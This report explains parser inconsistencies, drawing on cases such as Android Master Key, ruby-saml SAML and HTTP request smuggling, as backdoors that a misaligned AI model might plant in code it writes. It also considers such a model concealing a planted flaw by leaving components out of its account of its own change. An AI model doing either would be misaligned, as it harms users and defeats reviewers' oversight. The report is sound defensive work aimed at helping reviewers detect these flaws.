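# Parser inconsistencies as possible backdoors in AI-written code

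## What a parser inconsistency is, and how it could serve as a backdoor

A parser inconsistency, called a parser differential in the research literature, is a software flaw in which two components of a system interpret the same input differently. It matters to security because one component often checks an input while another acts on it, and a harmful input can pass the check if the two interpret it differently. In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues credit the concept to Dan Kaminsky, Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson, who demonstrated more than 20 such inconsistencies among the programs that handle website certificates. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith trace examples back to 2000 and describe later ones in web addresses, email and PDF documents.

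Ali and Smith attribute these flaws to programming and design mistakes. But AI systems now write a large share of new software, and a model might leave a parser inconsistency in its code on purpose. The people who check the code might not notice it.

### Parsers, grammars and valid input

A parser is the part of a program that turns input, which arrives as a sequence of bytes or characters, into a structure the program can use. For example, a calendar program's parser turns "03/04/2026" into a day, a month and a year. A grammar is the set of rules that defines exactly which inputs are valid and what structure each one has. The calendar's grammar might require two digits, a slash, two more digits, another slash and four digits. The input "next Tuesday" would then be invalid, and a sound parser would reject it before the rest of the program acted on it.

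Suppose a company has a program in New York that approves visitors' passes and a program in London that opens the door. The New York program reads the date 03/04/2026 on a pass as 4 March and approves the visit for that day. The London program reads the same date as 3 April, so it lets the visitor in on a day that nobody approved. Each parser accepts only well-formed dates and follows the custom of its own country, so a tester who tried either one alone would find nothing wrong.

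Ali and Smith begin with a formal model of the case where both parsers accept the same valid input but build different structures from it. They had to widen the model to account for their 18 examples. Often the input is invalid, but both parsers accept it and read it differently. Sometimes the parsers build identical structures, but the components attach different meanings to them. A checker therefore has to compare both which inputs the parsers accept and how each component interprets the inputs that both accept, including those that both should have rejected.

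### The Android Master Key flaw

Android apps are distributed as packages. Each package is a ZIP archive, a single file that contains many others and a table of contents. The developer signs the package so that phones can detect changes to it. In outline, the package includes a list with a digest of every file (a short fingerprint of its contents), and the developer's signature covers the list. Before installation, a component called the verifier recomputes the digests and compares them with the list. If a file has changed, its digest doesn't match, and the phone refuses to install the package.

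The ZIP format allows an archive to hold two files with the same name. *Subverting Android package verification* (Edge, 2013) reports that Android's verifier used the last of these files, while the app itself used the first. A package with a duplicated name could therefore pass the check with the developer's own file and then run someone else's, even though the cryptography worked correctly.

Ali and Smith traced the difference to how each parser stored the table of contents in memory. The verifier's parser, written in Java, indexed entries by name, so a later entry overwrote an earlier one with the same name. The installer's parser, written in C, kept both entries, and its search stopped at the first match. (Ali and Smith reverse the order in their opening summary, but their root-cause analysis agrees with Edge and with Cisco Talos, a security research group that wrote a detector for the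 flaw.) The difference resulted from two ordinary ways of storing a list, so nobody need have decided which copy each parser should use.

The flaw is in the CVE catalogue, the public list of specific, known software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2013-4787 Detail*, the US government's record of it, lists Android 1.6 to 4.2 as affected, and Edge put the number of exposed devices in the hundreds of millions. Bluebox Security reported the flaw to Google in February 2013, and Google had a patch in its internal code by 18 February. The details did not become public until July, when the makers of CyanogenMod, a community version of Android, applied the same patch. By 10 July, Edge knew of one phone model that had received the fix, the Galaxy S4. The danger came from apps that people installed from outside Google's app shop, because Google blocked packages with duplicate names in the shop and found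 none there when the blocking began.

In Android's *Remove support for duplicate file entries*, Google's programmers changed four lines to make the Java parser stop with an error as soon as a name appeared twice. This made the ambiguous archive invalid instead of specifying which copy to use, and Android does not install a package that the verifier rejects. They also added a test that builds such an archive and fails unless the parser rejects it.

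That fixed one disagreement between the two parsers, but they had others, including one about the length of a header field. Momot and colleagues note that the remedy "eventually" included using the same parser for both jobs. *Unify zipfile implementations* (Kamath, 2013) moved ZIP-reading code out of one part of Android into a standalone library, which was stricter than the old code and refused duplicate names. Google merged it on 6 December 2013, about ten months after Bluebox's report (Kamath, *Merge "Unify zipfile implementations"*, 2013). A further change, Kamath's *Reimplement ZipFileRO in terms of libziparchive*, used that library to rebuild a parser that Android used during installation, so that the parser shared its code with the runtime that executes apps and with "critical java code". Root's *Reconcile differences between zip implementations* instead kept two parsers and edited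 them to behave alike.

Keeping two parsers consistent takes ongoing work. Eleven years after the Master Key patch, Mingaleev (2024), in *Do not accept zip files with invalid headers*, brought a Java ZIP parser in Android closer to the shared library's behavior, but the two still handled empty archives differently. A single library can also be inconsistent. Pai (2025), in *ZipFile::entries and ZipFile::getInputStream not consistent with each other*, fixed a case in OpenJDK, the open-source edition of Java, in which a program could ask for one listed file and receive the contents of another with the same name.

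### Why each component can look correct alone

The verifier's Java parser stores entries by name, and a later entry replaces an earlier one. The C parser's search returns the first match. Both behaviors are common in ordinary code, and neither breaks the ZIP format's rules, since the format permits duplicate names and, as Ali and Smith point out, does not specify which file to use. But Android did break the rule that the phone must install the same file it verified. A reviewer can read every line of either parser without finding this problem, because it depends on how the two parsers behave together, which is why Ali and Smith write that the components "may individually appear bug-free".

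Somebody knew about at least part of the ambiguity. According to a comment in the installation-side parser that Kamath later rebuilt, if two entries had the same name, one would be "chosen at semi-random". The comment openly described that parser's behavior, but to see a security flaw in it, a reader also had to ask which other component read the same archive and whether it would choose the same entry.

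The claim that the flaw lies in no single line has exceptions. The parsers disagreed over the header field because the verifier treated a number that can only be positive as one that could be negative, and a careful reviewer could have found that error in one file. Momot and colleagues would also find fault with the individual parsers in the duplicate-name case. They belong to LangSec, a school of research that wants programs to check that the whole input is valid before using it. By that standard, a parser that silently picks one of two conflicting files is wrong, whatever the other parser does. The standard is useful because a reviewer can apply it to one component alone. It is stricter than the ZIP format, though, and the Java parser didn't meet it for duplicate names until the patch.

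### From flaw to backdoor

A backdoor is a way around a program's security that someone has deliberately put there without the owner's knowledge. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a hidden trigger inside a model, but here it means something in the code that a model writes. Neither Edge nor Ali and Smith suggest that anyone planted the Master Key flaw, but for someone who knew of it, it would have worked much like a planted one. It allowed an attacker to bypass the signature check on phones from many makers without a stolen key, while the check still worked normally for every ordinary package. An accidental flaw and a backdoor can consist of the same lines of code and differ only in the author's intent.

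A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. Whether such a model could use a parser inconsistency as a backdoor when asked to write input-handling code depends on whether an AI system can write such a flaw, whether it would, whether checking would miss it, and whether anyone could then reach it with input.

Writing a parser inconsistency is probably easier than choosing one that is useful to an attacker. Android's programmers produced a very serious one unintentionally. AI coding tools may also create the conditions for one by accident, since a disagreement needs two parsers and a tool that ignores the existing parser will write another. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports a finding by the company DesignVerse that unmanaged coding agents used firms' own code less than 60% of the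 time on legacy systems. This is a vendor's figure for code reuse in general, so it suggests how a second parser could arise but not how often one does. It also doesn't show whether a model could choose a disagreement that gives an attacker a particular kind of access, which requires understanding both components and what they protect.

The Master Key case is not evidence about whether a model would deliberately plant a parser inconsistency as a backdoor. Even if it would not, a model with no hidden aims can still introduce one by mistake, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it just as easily.

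The Android flaw is some evidence that checking could miss a parser inconsistency. It had been present since Android 1.6, released in 2009, so it sat in widely used, publicly readable code for more than three years before Bluebox reported it. This shows how long such a flaw can last when few people are looking for it, but not how well a reviewer would do if given both parsers and told to compare them.

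A disagreement between two parsers can do harm only if someone can send an input through both and reach something of value through the second. Google blocked one way of exploiting the Master Key flaw by screening apps in its store, but the flaw remained dangerous because people also installed apps from elsewhere. To use a planted flaw, the model or a person it has told must also be able to deliver the input later.

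A backdoor does harm only if the model is able and inclined to plant it, the check misses it, and hostile input can reach it. The person checking the code can do little about the model's ability or inclination, but can do a good deal about the other two conditions.

### How much code AI systems now write

AI writes most of the code at the companies that build the models. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Anthropic's amended stock-market filing. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade report on the original filing, also gives 90%. The Decoder had reported a share of more than 80% for the second quarter of the year. Google's chief executive, Sundar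 Pichai, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

Two surveys by software companies suggest a share closer to half. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a JetBrains survey in which 47% of code was AI-generated and 90% of developers used coding agents every week. Respondents to a Sonar survey estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable because Sonar's also includes code that AI only assisted, and EconoTimes cautions that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured.

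The amount of code each reviewer must check may matter more than the percentage. Google's figure covers code that its engineers approved, so human approval is still required, but review is under strain. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, a larger share of changes needed revision, and review became the bottleneck. The increase in revisions suggests that reviewers are not approving everything. But the study measures the effort that goes into review, which is a poor guide to whether a reviewer would notice two parsers disagreeing, particularly when a change contains only one of them.

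### The steps of a check

The checker first looks for every pair of components that read the same input. On Android, the verifier and the installer would have been an obvious pair. Later steps can't catch problems in a pair missed at this stage. The checker then compares each pair with the known kinds of inconsistency, such as duplicate names, and runs differential tests, in which it gives both parsers the same inputs and examines every disagreement.

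People and AI reviewers also read the code. If they find nothing, the code may be clean, or they may be unable to spot this kind of flaw. To find out which, the checker adds known flaws to a test copy and counts how many the reviewers find. When a real inconsistency turns up, somebody has to judge whether it was accidental or deliberate, because the answer affects how far to distrust the model's other work. The flaw needs fixing either way. One fix is to refuse the ambiguous input, as Google did in February 2013. Another is to use one parser for both jobs, which took until at least that December.

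## Finding where one input is read twice

The check starts by listing, for each input an outsider can send, every component that interprets it. For an Android app package, this list would have shown that the installer relied on the verifier's approval but read the archive again itself.

### Building the inventory

The checker takes one input at a time, such as a login message or an uploaded file, and goes through these steps:

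1. Follow the input from where it enters the system to the last place that uses it, and write down every component that interprets it. Many of these won't have "parser" in their name. A line of code that splits an email address at the @ sign is a parser. A database that decides whether two names match belongs on the list too.
2. For each component, note which part of the input it reads, which library and version does the reading, and what happens if the input is malformed.
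3. Note what each component hands on. If it hands on the structure it has built, the next component has no need to parse the input again. If it hands on the original bytes, the next component will interpret them for itself.
4. Mark every place where a component relies on another's decision about the input (that the signature is valid, for example) but does its own reading.

The marks show where a disagreement could affect security, so unmarked pairs can usually wait. For example, if a thumbnail generator and a word counter read a document differently, the worst result is probably an incorrect thumbnail.

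To list the components that read an input, the checker should use the code, the package list and the running system rather than rely on an AI model's description of its own change. A model that had planted a flaw might leave out a component to hide it, and an honest model might miss another part of the system that reads the same input.

### Pairs that recur

A few pairs of components are common enough to look for specifically. *Parser differentials* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, gives two examples: a validator and the component that acts on what it approved, and a proxy and the server behind it.

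The visitors' passes in New York and London were an example of a validator and a consumer reading the same input. Sometimes the consumer is a component that few people would think of as a parser. Drupal's *SAML Authentication* (2026), a security notice of 2 December, concerns an add-on that lets people log in to a website through an outside login service. The add-on could link an incoming identity to an existing account with the same email address, and it used the database to compare the addresses. Some databases ignore accents when they compare text, so two different addresses could match, and an attacker could log in as another user. A reviewer who listed only the code that parses login messages would have missed the database.

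When one component verifies a signature and another uses the signed data, as on Android, the second may use something the signature didn't cover. *The Fragile Lock*, by the security company PortSwigger, reports that many login systems use separate modules for the two jobs, and that some use different parsers.

A proxy is a server that forwards requests to another server, often after rejecting those that a visitor isn't allowed to make. The second server then parses each forwarded request again. The two programs often come from different makers, so a reviewer may find no sign in either program's source code that the two are used together. The reviewer needs to check the configuration that connects them.

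The last pair can involve a single parser. A program reads a document, writes it out again and later reads what it wrote. If the second reading differs from the first, any check made the first time may no longer hold. Counting parsers won't reveal this, so the inventory needs an entry for each reading. In 2021, Juho Forsén of the team-chat company Mattermost published "round-trip" flaws of this kind involving XML, a text format that organizes data with nested, named tags. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* credits these flaws with helping to inspire an attack on ruby-saml, a widely used login library.

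### Questions for an AI-written change

Once an inventory exists, a reviewer can update it for each change instead of starting again. Changes that add a second parser, a hand-written parser, or a fallback for malformed input deserve particular attention.

A second parser is easiest to spot as a new entry in the package list. It may be there for an ordinary reason. The ruby-saml library used two parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, and GitHub's best guess is that the developers added Nokogiri for a feature that REXML lacked at the time. An AI tool could easily do the same when asked for one missing feature. The reviewer should check whether the new parser replaces the old one everywhere or each now reads part of the same input.

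A hand-written parser doesn't appear in the package list. It may be only a search pattern that pulls a username out of a message, or a few lines that split text at commas. The reviewer has to look for code that extracts information from raw text, then check whether the system already has a parser for that format.

A fallback is code that carries on when parsing fails, perhaps by trying a more lenient parser or substituting an empty value. It creates an interpretation that applies only to malformed input, which ordinary tests rarely include. Some fallbacks are built into a library's normal behavior. Nokogiri, for instance, records certain XML errors in a list instead of stopping the program, and GitHub points out that the calling program has to check that list. An AI-written change that calls such a parser without checking the recorded errors accepts malformed input, even though it contains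 no obvious fallback code.

A change can also create a marked pair without adding a parser, for example by removing a step that rejected bad input or by starting to rely on a check that another component already makes. The changed lines may contain only one half of the pair, so the reviewer has to search the rest of the codebase for other code that reads the same input.

### Two parsers in one signature check

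SAML is a standard that lets people use one organization's login system to sign in to many other services. The login system, called the identity provider, sends the service an XML message containing an assertion, which states who the user is. The message travels through the user's browser, so the service has to check a digital signature to make sure nobody has altered it. The ruby-saml library does this for Ruby programs. Its page on RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, lists about 120 million downloads across all versions (*ruby-saml 1.18.1*, 2025).

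A SAML signature sits inside the message it protects. GitHub explains, in an account of its own login system, that the service has to parse the message to find the signature, before it has any reason to trust the message. *SAML* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, includes these embedded signatures among the design faults that leave SAML open to parser inconsistencies, even though the problem has been known for decades.

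To sign an assertion, the identity provider converts it to a canonical form, a standard spelling that removes differences such as attribute order, and computes a digest of the result. It then puts the digest in a block called SignedInfo and signs that block. The service must then compute its own digest of the assertion it received, compare this with the digest in the message, and check the signature against SignedInfo. The signature protects the assertion only if the message digest used in the comparison comes from the same SignedInfo block that passes the signature check.

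In ruby-saml, each comparison took one side from each parser:

| Comparison | Supplied by Nokogiri | Supplied by REXML |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assertion unchanged? | The assertion, from which the library computed a digest | The digest to compare it with |
| Is the signature genuine? | The SignedInfo block | The signature value |

Both parsers searched the message for its first signature, which worked if they found the same one. If they found different ones, the library could match the genuine signature to a genuine SignedInfo block, but match a forged assertion to a digest that the identity provider had never signed. The genuine block contained its own digest, but the library didn't use it. An attacker with any one valid signature made with the organization's key could log in as any of its users.

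GitHub notes that the library had already extracted the signed block to verify it. If it had taken the digest from that block, the check would have been secure in this case even with two parsers. An inventory should therefore name the parsers and also trace each value used in a security decision back to the parse that supplied it.

### What the reviewers could see

In 2024, GitHub was considering the ruby-saml library for its own logins and asked researchers to examine it. One of them, known as ahacker1, had already found a different login bypass in the library. Peter Stöckli of GitHub's Security Lab was reviewing the code at the same time, and both noticed that the signature check used two XML parsers.

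They still had to work out whether a disagreement could affect the result, find one, and turn it into a working attack. On 4 November 2024, GitHub received a report from ahacker1 that demonstrated a bypass. Eight days later, Stöckli had found another with the help of a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs. According to GitHub Security Lab, the two flaws had essentially the same cause. The first, CVE-2025-25291, involved document type declarations, an optional part of an XML file that can define its structure. The second, CVE-2025-25292, involved namespaces, which distinguish tags that have the same name but come from different vocabularies. Stöckli's discovery made GitHub's planned repairs for the first flaw useless.

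Reviewers could see the pairing because the calls to both parsers were in the same function, but they couldn't see the disagreements, which came from how two other libraries handled unusual XML. A reviewer who finds such a pair should report it immediately, without waiting for an input that proves the danger. This is especially useful against a planted flaw, because the reviewer doesn't have to guess which disagreement the author had in mind.

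GitHub cautions that two parsers in a security check don't automatically give an attacker a way in, and it counts using multiple parsers among the measures that reduce risk in its own login system. The reviewer has to determine whether the code needs the two readings to agree and, if so, what happens when they don't.

The case is also weak evidence about ordinary review, because the reviewers were security specialists examining login code for flaws, and one of them already knew the library well. Release notes collected by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, mention both REXML and Nokogiri by January 2015, so the pairing had probably been in public code for almost ten years. In that time the maintainers fixed other flaws that affected logins, including one in 2016 that let attackers move signed content around, one in 2018 in the handling of comments inside text, and the 2024 flaw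 that ahacker1 reported. People evidently returned to the code several times before anyone reported that the two parsers could disagree.

### The first fix and the December follow-up

Sixto Martín, the library's maintainer, and ahacker1 considered removing one parser early on, but this would have broken programs that depended on the library's existing interface, so they looked for a compatible fix. On 12 March 2025 Martín released version 1.12.4 for an older series of the library and 1.18.0 for the current one, both of which kept the two parsers. GitHub regarded the missing connection between the two comparisons as the more fundamental fault, and expected a later major release to drop a parser. But the newest version that ecosyste.ms listed in June 2026 was 1.18.1, from July 2025, which still requires both parsers according to RubyGems.

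PortSwigger reports that version 1.12.4 added two checks, which rejected messages containing document type declarations and XML that wasn't well formed. These stopped PortSwigger's original attack, but each comparison still used one value from REXML and one from Nokogiri. A PortSwigger researcher then found that the two parsers also disagreed over namespaces, even in well-formed documents without document type declarations. This flaw became CVE-2025-66567 in December 2025, and NVD's *CVE-2025-66567 Detail* (2025) attributes it to an incomplete fix for CVE-2025-25292.

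The other December flaw, CVE-2025-66568, came from how ruby-saml handled a failed conversion. Nokogiri uses a library called libxml2 to convert XML to canonical form. If the conversion failed, ruby-saml could receive an empty string and compute a digest of it as though the conversion had worked, so the digest covered none of the assertion's contents. OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the fault in *GHSA-x4h9-gwv3-r4m4* (2025). Reviewers should look for fallbacks of this kind. The safe response to a failed conversion is to refuse the login.

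The advisories are confusing about which versions are safe. GitLab's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025), a record of one of the March flaws, names both 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 as fixed versions, as does GitLab's record of CVE-2025-25292, the flaw whose fix proved incomplete. The version ranges in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) and *CVE-2025-66568* (2025) cover everything before 1.18.0, and OSV lists 1.13.0 to 1.17.0 individually as affected by the second flaw. But the descriptions in the same two GitLab records give the affected versions as "up to and including 1.12.4", which, taken literally, would make 1.13.0 to 1.17.0 safe. The wording probably comes from the two parallel release series, since 1.12.4 and 1.18.0 came out on the same day.

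The ranges give a consistent answer:

| ruby-saml version | March 2025 flaws | December 2025 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1.12.4 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 1.12.4 | Listed as fixed, but one fix was incomplete | Vulnerable |
| 1.13.0 to 1.17.0 | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| 1.18.0 and later | Fixed | Not vulnerable |

Users of the library therefore need at least version 1.18.0, and preferably 1.18.1, which also fixes a flaw that let an attacker overload a service with a very large message. Someone who followed only the March advisories could have chosen 1.12.4 and remained exposed. OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025), last modified in October 2026, still lists 1.12.4 as a fixed version.

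Searching by category can also mislead a checker. The CWE catalogue, a public list of types of software weakness, has an entry called "Interpretation Conflict". GitLab files CVE-2025-25291 under both that entry and faulty signature checking. But it files CVE-2025-66567, which involves the same two parsers, only under faulty signature checking, so a checker who searched GitLab's records for interpretation conflicts would find only the first flaw.

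### What an inventory misses

An inventory that lists only library names can miss the parsers inside them. Nokogiri, for example, is largely a common interface to other parsers. It uses libxml2 in the standard version of Ruby and Xerces in the version that runs on Java. An entry for "Nokogiri" could mean either, and the difference affected security. OSV's *GHSA-wx95-c6cv-8532* (2026) traces the empty string to a missing error check in Nokogiri's code for standard Ruby. The Java version correctly raised an error. The same application code could therefore reject a failed conversion on Java but accept it on standard Ruby.

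The fault was present from Nokogiri 1.5.1 until version 1.19.1 in February 2026. Nokogiri's maintainers rated it only medium in severity, reasoning that a parsing library has no clear security boundary in this area. That is reasonable for Nokogiri in isolation, but the resulting flaw in ruby-saml was critical. A checker who reads only the most severe advisories for each library would miss faults like this. For each marked pair, it is worth checking which underlying parser the library uses and what it returns when it fails.

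The installed version may also be older than the newest one. In August 2026, six months after the fix, Debian's security tracker page *CVE-2026-79772* still marked the Nokogiri packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable.

An inventory also goes out of date, because a new version of a library can change how it interprets an input while the application's own code stays the same. The checker therefore has to revisit the marked pairs whenever one of their parsers changes. Even after a review had found critical flaws, GitHub decided that no single examination could give enough confidence in code as complex as its SAML handling.

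## Recognising the known kinds of inconsistency

For each pair of components marked in the inventory, the checker has to work out how the two might disagree. Ali and Smith sorted their 18 examples into eight root causes: programming errors, disputed delimiters, one format nested inside another, differing canonical forms, ignored meaning, duplicate keys, differences between what a person sees and what the machine reads, and ambiguous specifications. The checker can go through this list and ask whether each cause could make the two components disagree.

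Two parsers that pass all eight checks may still disagree. Ali and Smith chose flaws whose cause they could establish from public information, and didn't try to list every known inconsistency. They kept only a few examples for each cause, so the number of examples doesn't show how common a cause is. The causes also overlap, and one flaw can have several.

They also traced each cause to a stage of development. Programming errors and disputed delimiters arise when someone writes a parser, so a reviewer may find them in an AI-written change. Nested formats and differing canonical forms arise when someone decides which components to connect, and an ambiguous specification exists before anyone writes code. To find these last three causes, the reviewer also has to read the system's design and the format's documentation, because the changed lines may be correct in themselves.

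### Programming errors

Sometimes two programmers mean to follow the same rules, but one makes a mistake. The mistake often involves a number, as when Android's verifier misread the length of a header field.

Websites prove their identity with certificates that follow a standard called X.509. Each field in a certificate has a numeric label, and the standard sets no upper limit on the numbers. Some programs stored them in a fixed amount of space, so a large enough number wrapped around to a small one, like an odometer that runs past its last digit. Kaminsky and colleagues found that an attacker could choose a label that one program read as "common name", the field that holds the website's name, and another read as something else. The two programs could then match the same certificate to different websites. A parser avoids this by rejecting any number too large for it to store.

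The same researchers found a related problem in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The library treated a label with leading zeros as different from the same label without them, but left the zeros out when it printed the certificate as text. A program that read the printed text would therefore treat two different labels as one. For this reason, the inventory should include code that extracts facts from another program's printed output.

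A single-character mistake can also make parsers inconsistent. Apple's iOS stores apps' permissions in XML, and in 2020 a researcher known as Siguza found that its XML parsers handled a malformed comment differently. After the opening of the comment, one parser moved forward three characters and another moved only two, so the second read one character twice and treated the comment as already closed. One parser therefore skipped text that the other read as permissions.

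A case from October 2025 involves tar, an archive format that stores files one after another, each behind a header that gives its size. The older ustar header has a size field, which a later extension called PAX can override. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *astral-tokio-tar Vulnerable to PAX Header Desynchronization* (2025), describes a Rust library that used the ustar size to find the next header even when PAX had overridden it. (MITRE is the US nonprofit that runs the CVE and CWE catalogues.) When the ustar size was zero, as it often was, the library didn't skip the file's contents and began reading them as headers.

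This matters most when the file is itself a tar archive, because the library then treats the inner archive's files as part of the outer one. *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)*, by Edera, the security company that reported the flaw, describes a system that scans an archive before unpacking it. The scanner approves the outer files, and the faulty library then unpacks the unscanned inner files as well. Edera's patch gives the PAX size priority, checks that the two headers are consistent, and enforces strict boundaries between headers and contents. Version 0.5.6 of the library includes a fix.

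OSV's *RUSTSEC-2025-0110* (2025) reports that the flaw affected several Rust tar libraries, all derived from one earlier copy of the code. A checker who finds that two parsers agree should therefore find out whether they derive from the same code. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, and a third parser derived from different code may read the same archive differently.

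When reviewing a change, the checker should look closely at hand-written arithmetic on lengths and positions. If the format gives the same fact in two places, the checker should find out which place each line of code reads it from and what happens when the two conflict.

### Disputed delimiters

A delimiter marks where a field or a message ends. If two parsers disagree about it, one may stop early and miss part of the input, or treat the rest as a new field or message.

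Many inconsistencies of this kind involve the null byte, a character with the value zero. Programs written in C treat it as the end of a piece of text, while many other languages treat it as an ordinary character. Ali and Smith's earliest example, from 2000, is a web shop written in Perl that let visitors request only files whose names ended in "html". Perl read the whole name, so the name passed the check. The system call that opened the file stopped reading at a null byte in the middle of the name, so it opened a different file, which the visitor had no right to see.

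Website certificates had the same problem. The authority that issued a certificate might read the whole name and find a domain that the applicant owned, while a browser that stopped at the null byte would read only the beginning, which could be a bank's domain.

HTTP request smuggling is a large class of flaws in which two programs read the same web request as ending in different places. Browsers and web servers communicate over HTTP, which allows several requests to follow one another on a single connection. A request can mark its end by giving its length in a header or by arriving in chunks that each begin with their size. If a request uses both methods, or gives two different lengths, a proxy may follow one while the server behind it follows the other. The server may then finish the request early and treat the leftover bytes as a new request, which the proxy never examined.

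According to MITRE's *CWE-444*, the catalogue entry for this class, an attacker may get a request past a firewall, or cause a cache to store one page under another page's address, so that later visitors receive the wrong page. Of the fixes it recommends, using a server that parses requests strictly addresses the cause, while marking every page as non-cacheable prevents only the harm done through caches. It also recommends encrypted connections, but encryption protects a message in transit and doesn't change how the proxy and the server divide it afterwards. One of the entry's own examples is a flaw in a proxy that supports encryption.

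On 14 October 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw of this kind in ASP.NET Core, its framework for building web applications. Microsoft's *Understanding CVE-2025-55315* (2025) explains that Kestrel, the framework's web server, failed under certain conditions to validate the boundaries of a request. *Microsoft ASP.NET* (2025), an entry in the security company Rapid7's database, attributes the flaw to how Kestrel handled line breaks and chunk extensions, which are optional notes after a chunk's size. According to the affected ranges in *CVE-2025-55315* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, versions 2.3.6, 8.0.21 and 9.0.10 contain the fixes.

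Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, which reflects the worst case, but acknowledged that not every application was vulnerable. The danger depends, for example, on whether the application relies on headers for security decisions or skips some checks because of a request's structure. Microsoft also tells administrators to confirm that their proxies convert requests to a standard form and detect smuggling attempts. A checker who finds an old version of Kestrel should report it immediately, but needs to examine the proxy and the application to judge what an attacker could have done.

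### One format nested in another

Many messages contain one format inside another. If two parsers decode the inner encoding differently, they can also produce different structures for everything built on it.

Zoom, the video-conferencing service, sends chat messages as XML. The sender's program creates an XML message, Zoom's server parses it and writes a new one, and the recipient's program parses that. The XML is encoded in UTF-8, where a character takes one or more bytes. The first byte of a multi-byte character indicates how many bytes it has, and the remaining bytes must follow a set pattern.

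Researchers found in 2022 that two XML parsers handled malformed characters differently. When a byte marked the start of a three-byte character but the next two bytes were not valid continuations, one parser still read a single character, while the other read three. If those bytes fell at the edge of an XML tag, one parser found a tag that the other didn't. An attacker could use this to send data that the server treated as one message but the recipient's program treated as two, with the second under the attacker's control.

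Ali and Smith traced the cause to a missing check. The fix made the parser in libexpat, an XML library, reject malformed encoding. The XML code did not have to change, because the error was one layer below it. In a similar system, the checker should list each layer of the format separately and confirm that the program validates the lowest layer completely before it reads the next.

A program can also create the problem when it writes a message for another program. Poll's *LangSec revisited* distinguishes flaws in processing input from flaws in forwarding it. In a forwarding flaw, the receiving program's parser may be correct, but the sender has built the message by joining pieces of text, and part of what a user typed becomes a command. The standard example is SQL injection, in which an attacker's text alters a database query. Ali and Smith note that one could count it as a parser inconsistency.

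Poll regards heavy use of plain text strings as a warning sign. A string can hold an email address, a web address or a database query, and its type doesn't show which, or whether anyone has validated it. The same string may also pass through several parsers. A reviewer of an AI-written change can search for code that builds XML, JSON or a database query by joining strings. A library function that keeps the user's text separate from the surrounding structure is safer.

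Adding protective characters to all input as it arrives is not a good substitute, because the right characters depend on where the text will end up. Poll cites the programming language PHP, which once did this automatically. Its developers removed the feature in 2012.

### Differing canonical forms

Programs often convert equivalent spellings to a canonical form before comparing them. A browser, for instance, changes capital letters in a domain name to lower case. A security check can fail if two components use different conversion rules, or if one compares the text before converting it.

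CVE-2020-5902, which F5 Networks patched in 2020, affected the web interface that administrators use to control the company's equipment for managing network traffic. One web server, Apache httpd, received requests and forwarded only those whose addresses met certain criteria to a second server, Apache Tomcat, which carried them out. Both converted the address to a canonical form, but they treated semicolons differently. Httpd left a semicolon and the text after it in place, while Tomcat treated that text as an optional parameter and removed everything from the semicolon to the next slash. Tomcat could therefore use a different address from the one httpd had approved, which allowed an attacker to reach restricted files and run code on the device.

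MITRE's *CWE-20*, the catalogue entry for poor input validation, advises programmers to decode input and convert it to canonical form before validating it. This is sound advice for a single component, but it wouldn't have been enough here because the two servers used different canonical forms. Making the proxy reject addresses with semicolons would have closed this gap. Applying the same conversion rules in both servers would have dealt with other differences too.

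A flaw published in September 2026 did break the rule about order. GCVE's *CWE-436*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes an advisory about fast-uri, a library that handles web addresses. The library also parses "mailto" links, which open an email with some fields already filled in. It compared each field's name with a list of reserved names, such as "to" and "subject", before decoding the name. An encoded reserved name could therefore pass as an unknown field and become a reserved one once decoded, which let an attacker insert email headers.

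The reviewer should check the order of operations whenever code compares a name, an address or a file path with a list. Decoding twice is also dangerous because the second round can produce text that was never checked. MITRE suggests repeating the conversion until the text stops changing, but warns that this can alter legitimate input.

### Ignored meaning

Even when two parsers build identical structures, one component may act on an instruction that the other treats as irrelevant.

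GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, had such a flaw in its file uploads. Every web request has a method, such as PUT, which usually stores something at an address, or POST, which submits data. GitLab's proxy, written in the language Go, rewrote every PUT request before passing it to the main application. The application used the Ruby on Rails framework, which recognizes an extra header that overrides the request's stated method. An attacker could send a POST request with this header set to PUT. The proxy ignored the header and forwarded the request unchanged, and the application then processed it as a PUT upload.

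Ali and Smith point out that the proxy and the framework both correctly read a POST request with an extra header, so comparing their parsers' output would show no difference. The HTTP standard they consulted doesn't mention using a header to override the request method. Frameworks added this feature partly because some programs can't create requests with less common methods. To find the flaw, a reviewer would have had to read the framework's documentation and check whether the proxy accounted for each feature.

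To remove such a disagreement, the application can stop accepting the override, or the proxy can refuse any request that contains it. Whenever a change adds a framework or turns on an optional feature, even without touching any parsing code, a reviewer should ask whether it gives meaning to a part of the input that an older check ignores.

### Duplicate keys

Many formats store information as pairs of a key and a value, such as "amount" and "50". If the same key appears twice with different values, a parser has to use one value, keep both or reject the input. The Android Master Key flaw arose because two parsers handled duplicate file names differently.

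JSON, a text format that web services use to exchange data, has the same weakness. Its specification recommends unique names but doesn't require them, and gives no rule for choosing between duplicates. Suppose a payment message contains two fields named "amount". The specification allows the component that checks the spending limit to read the first and the component that makes the payment to read the last.

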